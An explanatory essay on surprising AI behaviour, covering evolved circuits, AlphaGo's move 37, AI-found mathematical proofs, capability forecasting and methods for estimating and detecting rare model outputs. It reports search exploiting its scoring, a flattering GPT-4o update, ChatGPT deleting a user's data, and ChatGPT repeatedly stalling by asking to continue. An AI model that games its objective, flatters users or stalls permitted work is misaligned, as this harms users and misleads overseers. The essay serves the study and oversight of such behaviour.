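Thompson's program started with 50 random configurations, each a string of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored it on the difference in average output voltage between the two frequencies. It then bred the next 50 from the better ones, with a few random changes. The best of the first batch produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit was more or less copying its input to its output. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

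Thompson tested which cells mattered by fixing their outputs at constant values, one after another, and keeping each change that did not worsen the circuit's performance. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing one of them made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

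Engineers normally avoid such effects because they need to divide a circuit into parts they can reason about separately. They treat a logic gate as a device that outputs 0 or 1, although it is a group of transistors with a continuous range of behaviour. Thompson's program selected circuits only by their output, so it did not favour circuits an engineer could understand.

The oscilloscope showed that the circuit worked under the conditions in which it had evolved. In further tests, it worked perfectly over the ten-degree range of temperatures that the chip had experienced during evolution, but the output began to flicker when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population worked almost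 perfectly in the new location, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

The discovery was real but narrower than it first looked. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and voltages, so that a configuration could not score well by relying on the quirks of one chip.

A similar experiment produced a much less useful surprise. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Bird and Layzell tried in 2002 to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. One result instead worked as a radio, picking up electromagnetic interference in the laboratory. Like Thompson's circuit, it used physics that a designer would have left out of a simulation. But an oscillator has to generate its own wave, and this circuit would probably have failed without the interference.

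Modern chip designers look for shapes that people would not draw. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict how an irregular pattern of metal would carry a high-frequency signal. A search program could then try many patterns without running a slow physical simulation for each. The team, led from Princeton University, also built chips and measured them. Those measurements are the important evidence, because a search that relies on a network's predictions tends to find patterns whose performance the network overestimates.

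### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players usually make this kind of move closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it seems to give the opponent too much territory. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before he replied.

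AlphaGo included a network trained on human games to predict which move a person would play. David Silver, who led the project, later checked the network's estimate for move 37 and found a probability of about one in 10,000. The program played the move anyway because it also searched ahead through possible continuations and estimated who would win. This partly explains the surprise, since the search outweighed the low probability the network had learned from human games.

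AlphaGo's win is an independent check on its play as a whole. It is weaker evidence about move 37 alone, since the game had more than 200 moves and a program can win despite a mistake. A better test would be to have a stronger program play out the game many times from move 37 and from each alternative.

The fourth game shows why a move's strangeness is not evidence that it is good. AlphaGo's network also gave Lee's move 78 a probability of about one in 10,000. AlphaGo answered it badly, then played several moves that were both odd and poor, and lost. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis reported that the program still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79 and detected the problem only around move 87. Even when AlphaGo was confident in a surprising move, an outside check was therefore still needed.

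### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Move 37 was a single example, and people had to work out for themselves what general idea lay behind it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract such ideas and teach them. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. The researchers worked as follows:

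1. They took positions in which AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line of play to another, and recorded the network's internal activity along both lines.
2. They looked for a direction in that activity that separated the preferred lines from the rejected ones. Each such direction was a candidate concept.
3. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept if this student then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions of the same kind.
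4. They tested whether it was novel by comparing activity from AlphaZero's games with activity from human games. They kept the concept if the patterns in AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately.

Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations for those positions, then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

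Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words, so the players had to infer them from examples. This makes the result more impressive, but also makes it hard to tell what they learned. With only four players, practice at unusual puzzles could account for some of the improvement. An answer counted as correct if it matched what AlphaZero would have played. That standard is reasonable because AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, but it means the study measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than success in games.

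### A counterexample and its explanation

In mathematics, a strange output can be much easier to check than a chess concept. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a casual July 2026 post on X in which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the famous Jacobian conjecture. He found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5.

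The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never flattens any region, so two different inputs that are close enough together give different outputs. According to the conjecture, this is also true of inputs that are far apart.

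The counterexample takes three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* and returns

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can check by substitution. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) dates its computer-checked verification to the day of the announcement.

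In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explains why the formula looked like a miracle. The determinant of a map this complicated could have more than a thousand nonconstant terms, all of which have to cancel. A general map of the same degree has only a few hundred adjustable coefficients, so trying formulas at random would almost certainly have failed.

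Tao's post, which appeared a day after the announcement, rebuilds the map from something familiar, the multiplication of polynomials. Take a linear polynomial *L* and a quadratic one *Q*, and multiply them to get a cubic. Usually, three different pairs give the same cubic. For example, z³ − z is equal to

z × (z² − 1)

(z − 1) × (z² + z)

(z + 1) × (z² − z)

This supplies the shared outputs. Now suppose someone changes the coefficients of *L* and *Q* very slightly. The roots of the cubic (the values of *z* that make it zero) also move only slightly. As long as *L* and *Q* have no root in common, it remains clear which root came from *L*, so nearby pairs cannot be confused with one another. (One must also fix the scale, since doubling *L* and halving *Q* leaves the product unchanged. A single equation does this and also rules out common roots.)

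Multiplication therefore gives different outputs for nearby inputs but the same output for some distant ones, as a counterexample requires. The pairs must still be narrowed to a set that three freely chosen numbers can describe, so Tao keeps only those whose cubic has a certain coefficient equal to 1. He confirms by calculation that this works and gives the original formula, apart from trivial changes of variable.

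Even in this account, Tao writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why the last step works. Other explanations are less complete. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula but leave the coefficients as an open problem.

All these explanations address why the map is a counterexample, not what computation led Fable to produce it. Fable may have found the map by a completely different route. This hardly matters to a mathematician, who can check and study the formula without knowing where it came from. But Tao's reconstruction is much less useful for predicting whether Fable would solve the next problem.

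### Proofs that arrive before their readers

A counterexample is unusually easy to check because one short calculation settles the matter. Two counts suggest that AI does not mainly find counterexamples, so its mathematical surprises are not limited to this kind. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The ranking favours well-known problems, but a second count gave a similar share. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and 78 of the results (21%) were counterexamples (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

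Most of the others are general proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate hundreds of pages. Mathematicians therefore rely on programs such as Lean, which checks that each step follows logically from the previous ones, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. A person still has to read the statement being proved, because Lean cannot check that it is the one mathematicians care about. If a definition is mistranslated, the proof could be valid but prove the wrong theorem.

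This reading is sometimes easy. One paper in the release proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the spacing of the prime numbers, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Lean's standard definition of the function. A reader can check those nine lines and let the computer check the proof.

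The release included complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results. By 10 October, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

Understanding came more slowly, and the day after the release Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood hardly any of the proofs. One of them, which has a Lean certificate, settles the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. She found that the paper had irrelevant citations and a bizarre recursive construction at its centre, and that it was almost impossible to read without an AI's help. When she needed a basic property of the construction, she asked the model Astra,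 which pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that a little over six weeks after the release, Alpöge, working with Claude, posted a four-page announcement and a 17-million-line formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is too long for anyone to read from beginning to end.

Some mathematicians would say that a proof without understanding is only half a discovery. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Aaronson expects that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 results, they could do many other things with them. For example, Quanta reports that an earlier AI proof, on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, used ideas from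 a distant branch of mathematics, that people improved on the proof within weeks, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

Sometimes the ideas in an unexpected output are familiar. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two very different problems. He had used it in unexpected places himself, but not in those. The surprise was in the application, and Sauer was well placed to understand it because he already knew the method.

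STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its submission rules in response to the gap between proving a result and understanding it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. For 2027 it limited authors to five papers each, made submissions public, and required a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes, with at least one author visible, and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

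Even with these rules, the public list later had 1,665 papers, about twice the usual number. People who understand their work can also write faster with AI, so we can't infer from the increase how many authors failed to understand their own results. But the organisers evidently thought a correct proof was no longer good evidence that its author could explain it.

### The attempts that nobody celebrates

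Famous surprises are a biased sample because people mostly hear about the ones that held up when checked. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model to get the 372 results in the October release, or about 9%. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances in August, Willison noticed that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success.

Tests with a fixed list of problems avoid this difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AIs a budget of $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). This does not contradict the October results, because Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty, and the list left out any that AI had already solved. The score therefore probably understates how well AI would have done on Erdős's problems as a whole.

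A model's failures affect how much anyone should trust a new and unexplained result from it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model solves 370 problems out of 4,000 and writes wrong proofs that look right for a tenth of the remaining 3,630. That makes 363 wrong proofs, so a proof that looks right has only a slightly better than even chance of being correct. If reviewers catch 95% of the wrong ones, about 18 remain, or roughly 5% of the published proofs. A reader who saw only those published proofs would think the model far more reliable than it was.

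Discoveries are easier to identify in mathematics because proof-checking programs can reject nearly all the failures with little effort. Thompson could also test thousands of circuits automatically, at five seconds each. A surprising medical recommendation or business strategy may take years to test, and until then nobody can tell whether it is a discovery, like move 37, or a mistake, like the moves that lost AlphaGo the fourth game.

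## Can unexpected behaviour be foreseen?

Before releasing a model, a company would like to foresee any abilities that earlier models lacked and any rare outputs that no test has triggered. Trends across past models help somewhat in predicting new abilities but hardly help in predicting rare outputs, which depend more on how many people use the model and what they type.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

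In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On arithmetic problems, for instance, scores stayed close to zero across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. This sense of emergence differs from Bedau's weak emergence, which concerns what one can derive about a single system without simulating it.

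Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jump can come from the metric. Many of the tests gave credit only when the whole answer was right. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and that a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

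| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten tokens are right |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

On a test of 100 questions, where each answer is ten tokens long and every token must be correct, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 has about a 91% chance of scoring zero, so it looks as if it can't do the task. A series of models that improved steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 would seem to acquire the ability suddenly, near the end. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image networks by choosing a suitably strict scoring method.

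This accounts for many of the steep curves, but it doesn't make new abilities easy to foresee. The harsh score is often the one that matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, which makes it useless to its user even if the other 99 tokens are right.

A small error in forecasting a smooth measure, such as per-token accuracy, can also produce a large error in forecasting a harsh one, such as the share of answers with every token correct. If a developer expects a per-token accuracy of 0.97 on 100-token answers and the model reaches 0.99, the forecast success rate will be 5% and the actual rate 37%.

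The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, but in real answers they tend to cluster. If a model writes half its answers perfectly and gets half the tokens wrong in the rest, its average accuracy per token is 0.75. For ten-token answers, the formula gives a success rate of under 6%, but the true rate is about 50%. Two models with the same per-token accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how often they get a whole answer right.

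Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a steep curve on an all-or-nothing test is poor evidence of a real jump in ability, but they did not argue that such jumps are impossible. Their remedy, giving partial credit, works only for tasks that somebody has thought to test.

### Forecasting from loss

Pre-training loss, the average of −log *p* over the tokens of a text, can be measured without a list of tasks. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that it measures prediction rather than success at tasks, but finds that it still correlates remarkably well with how good models seem in practice.

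Loss is unusually predictable. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that it follows scaling laws, falling along a power-law curve as developers increase model size, data and computation. A developer can therefore use small models to estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it. A power law also implies diminishing returns. If ten times the computation cuts the loss by a tenth, for example, three such increases take it from 1.00 to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73.

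In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its base models (models before post-training) going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for using this measure as a basis for shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then at a rate of 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

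These numbers look small because they are logarithms. A fall of 0.022 makes the typical probability of the correct next token about 2% higher, and a fall of 0.156 makes it about 17% higher. Over a ten-token passage, these gains compound, making the probability of the whole passage about 25% and 376% higher, respectively.

On the earlier trend, a fall of 0.156 would have taken seven years. The steep fall was therefore a surprise even in the field's smoothest measure, and people disagree about its cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model the company finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also failed to scale up its pre-training during those two years. On this account, much of the steep fall is a backlog clearing, and the fall should slow once the backlog has gone. The timing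 fits, but gw offers this as the default explanation and does not claim to have proved it.

Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the figures may not account for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came long before February 2026, so it could distort the earlier slope but would not create the later one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. The blog's author doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of text to test on. Because there are so few models after the break, the steeper slope is also much less certain than the figure of 7.1 in METR's chart suggests.

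Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not be enough to predict what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over all tokens, and a skill may matter for only a few of them. Suppose 1% of the tokens in some text depend on a particular skill, and a new model raises the probability of getting those tokens right from 0.1 to 0.9. Its loss falls by only 0.01 × log 9, or about 0.022. That is the same as one ordinary year's progress at OpenAI before 2026, and getting very slightly better at everything could lower the loss by the same amount. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

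Loss also does not account for anything that happens after pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were about the same. Their scores for general capability were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

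Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much of models' improvement is not reflected in their loss. Among reasoning models with public weights, newer models were more capable than older ones with the same loss. Capability at a given loss rose at about 52% of the pace of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so someone who tracked only loss would miss roughly half of the progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading commercial models.

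Loss and ability have even changed pace at different times. OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability during the shift to reasoning models in that period. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Whether progress seems sudden can therefore still depend on the test, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued.

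The break of 2026 is the reverse case, since progress on loss sped up without a matching break in two general measures of capability. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. If so, a forecast of ability would need to account for at least this difference as well as loss.

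Prediction worked much better for the cascades in social networks, because Baumann and Starnini could measure in advance the one response that drove the cascades. Researchers can't make such a measurement for an ability that no model has shown yet.

### The arithmetic of rare outputs

A rare output is a different problem, because the model that produces it already exists and anyone with access can test it. The difficulty is the number of tests. If a behaviour occurs once in a million replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 tests is

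1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. In a billion uses, the same behaviour appears about 1,000 times. A company could test carefully, find nothing, release the model and face a steady stream of reports.

If 10,000 tests turn up no cases of a behaviour, the company can be reasonably confident that the behaviour occurs in no more than about 3 in 10,000 uses, because anything more frequent would go unseen in that many tests less than 5% of the time. A behaviour at that rate would still appear 300,000 times in a billion uses. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour at least once, the company would need to run about three million tests and check every reply.

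All this assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones and that the tests can detect the behaviour when it occurs. Neither is guaranteed, and Anthropic's usual tests missed all three of its serving bugs.

Very different situations can also have the same average rate. A rate of one in a million could mean that every prompt carries the same tiny risk, or that one prompt in 10,000 produces the behaviour 1% of the time and the others never do. In the second case, a developer who found those prompts could do something about them.

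### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic based a forecasting method on this difference between prompts. They estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the behaviour, rather than counting bad replies. When the behaviour is a particular piece of text, they can calculate this probability by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the text's tokens. This works even when the probability is one in a billion and the text would almost certainly never appear in testing.

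They then look only at the highest probabilities in the sample. The worst of 1,000 prompts is usually worse than the worst of 100, and Jones and colleagues found that it gets worse in a regular way. If *p* is the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts, then approximately

−log p = A / n^b

where *A* and *b* are constants fitted to the worst prompts in the test. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

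Some invented numbers illustrate the extrapolation. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−9 of producing a given behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the probability is 10^−4 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, about 0.2% for the worst of 100,000, and about 1.7% for the worst of a million. A behaviour that looked impossible in testing would then be quite likely to appear for some user.

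Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they tested, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry. The forecasts are more reliable for the order of magnitude of the risk than for its exact value, because small errors in the fit grow as the forecast extends further beyond the tested prompts. If the exponent in the example really shrinks by a quarter each time instead of a third, the worst of a million prompts has a probability of about 0.3%, and the forecast was nearly six times too high. A fit that relies on a handful of extreme prompts can easily be wrong by that much.

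A larger error can arise because the method assumes that real users' prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. People share prompts that get a forbidden answer, so a prompt expected to be one in a million can become common within a day. The test sample may also lack some unusual kinds of input, such as the strings that caused glitch-token failures, in which case the method has no trend to extend.

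### Climbing towards the extremes

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour that it had found during training or evaluation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). Several recent methods deliberately try to elicit such behaviour.

Ordinary red teaming, in which testers hunt for prompts that make a model misbehave, can find a failure but not how likely it is, because the testers have chosen the prompts for causing trouble. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe a search called RareTrap that keeps track of the probability as it goes. Their main example is a model that goes on writing for 20,000 tokens or more, which wastes a great deal of computation. The search works as follows:

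1. A program draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the token embeddings of a small Qwen model. The same numbers always give the same prompt.
2. It sends 1,000 of these prompts to the model under test and measures the length of each reply.
3. It keeps the 100 prompts with the longest replies. The shortest reply among them sets a threshold.
4. It makes small random changes to the numbers behind those 100 prompts, and accepts a new prompt only if its reply also reaches the threshold. This continues until there are 1,000 prompts again.
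5. It repeats the last two steps with the new set, so the threshold keeps rising until at least a tenth of the replies reach 20,000 tokens.

Each rise in the threshold selects a tenth of the remaining probability, so the program multiplies the fractions together. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final set passed 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or roughly one prompt in 3,000. The search used 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one reply that long on average, far too few for a reliable estimate.

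All the models in this table received prompts built with the same small Qwen model:

| Model | Chance of a reply of 20,000 tokens or more |
| --- | --- |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% |

Phi's figure came from the first 200 prompts, all of which triggered the behaviour, so no search for rare cases was needed. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's runaway replies, the model used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. Other models sometimes wrote that they were confused or repeating themselves, and then carried on.

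Eshra and colleagues checked four of their estimates for open models against plain random sampling. In each case, the average of five searches fell within the range that random sampling supported. They do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events, which would take too many prompts to check this way.

The percentages are useful for comparing models on the same prompts and for checking whether a repair has worked, but not for estimating how many customers will have a problem. The prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a formula, and the safety filter on Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 73% of them. Changing the formula can also change the percentages greatly. A 9-billion-weight Nemotron model produced runaway replies to 0.93% of the prompts built with Qwen's embeddings and to 54.5% of those built with its own.

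RareTrap can also find only behaviours that somebody has decided to score. It works well for length and repetition because they vary by degree, so the search can build on a slightly long reply to reach a very long one. If a model behaved normally until it met one exact password, there would be no intermediate scores to guide the search, and RareTrap would do little better than random sampling.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

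A developer who has changed a model can look for surprises without deciding in advance what to score, by comparing the new version with the old one. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to automate this comparison. The method needs only the two versions to start, whereas TURF started from a fault that somebody had already noticed in Tülu 3.

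The method first sorts a large collection of prompts into groups with similar subjects, and both models answer every prompt. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes one way in which the two models seem to differ. A language model can always produce some description of 20 pairs of texts, so each description must be tested on new answers. Another language model scores how well each new answer fits the description, without being told which model wrote the answer. The method keeps the description only if the scores separate the two models better than chance would, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

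To test this method, Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and left the other copy alone. They ran the method four times for each persona, counting only prompts about other subjects, and it recovered the persona in all 144 runs. On average, 65% of the prompt groups revealed it.

This test is fairly easy because an instruction to adopt a persona can affect almost every reply, while the goblin habit affected only a small share. Nobody can describe a difference that doesn't appear in the sample, and if a change in training makes a model do something strange once in 1,000 replies, a sample of 20 has only a 2% chance of including it.

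The researchers also applied the method to real changes, including reasoning distillation, in which a Llama model learned from many reasoning texts produced by DeepSeek-R1, and knowledge editing, which alters particular facts stored in a model's weights. On prompts about personality and opinions, an average of 108 of the 135 descriptions passed the test for distillation, compared with 41 for knowledge editing. This difference would be expected, since distillation changes a model much more broadly.

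But on a set of prompts designed to bring out stereotypes, the order was reversed, with about 25 of 50 descriptions passing for distillation and 37 for knowledge editing. A developer who used only the first set of prompts would have had a poor idea of how far the edits had spread. The method can reveal only differences that its prompts bring out, and it can't find a fault that both versions share.

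### Watching how users react

Users supply prompts that no tester would think of, and their reactions often show when something has gone wrong. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses these reactions. A reasoning model reads past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, and looks for places where the user's mood gets worse. It then considers whether ChatGPT did something that could have caused the change, and quotes its evidence. Finally, models group the cases to find patterns.

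Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This signal is real but weak. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, for instance, about 2% of those with a worsening mood would. The model that reads these conversations must therefore do nearly all the work of separating those with violations from those where the mood worsened for other reasons.

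Some of the cases would have been very hard to find in a laboratory. One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user lost all the data. Nothing in the code was obviously wrong until the user explained what had happened. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking whether to continue instead of doing the next step, though any one of those replies would probably have passed a test.

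To test the method, OpenAI compared conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The judge models detected differences that users had already complained about, such as GPT-5's cooler tone, although their prompts didn't specify what to look for. On a separate set of conversations labelled by human experts, GPT-5 was a better judge than the older o3, which was better than o1. Both results suggest that the method finds real faults, but they don't show what share it misses, because the first check relied on known differences and the labelled set contained only faults that someone had recognised.

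The most obvious faults this search could miss are those that please people. Users in the trial of the flattering GPT-4o update liked it, and a user in a delusional spiral may be delighted with every reply. Sheahan reports that the judges sometimes found problems that users seemed not to notice, but the search still begins with a change of mood. People may also be upset for reasons unconnected with the model. One possible scam came to light only because the judge mistook the distress in a begging message for the user's own.

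The method also works only after somebody has been harmed or annoyed. It can keep a fault from reaching many more people, but the user with the Excel macro had already lost the data.
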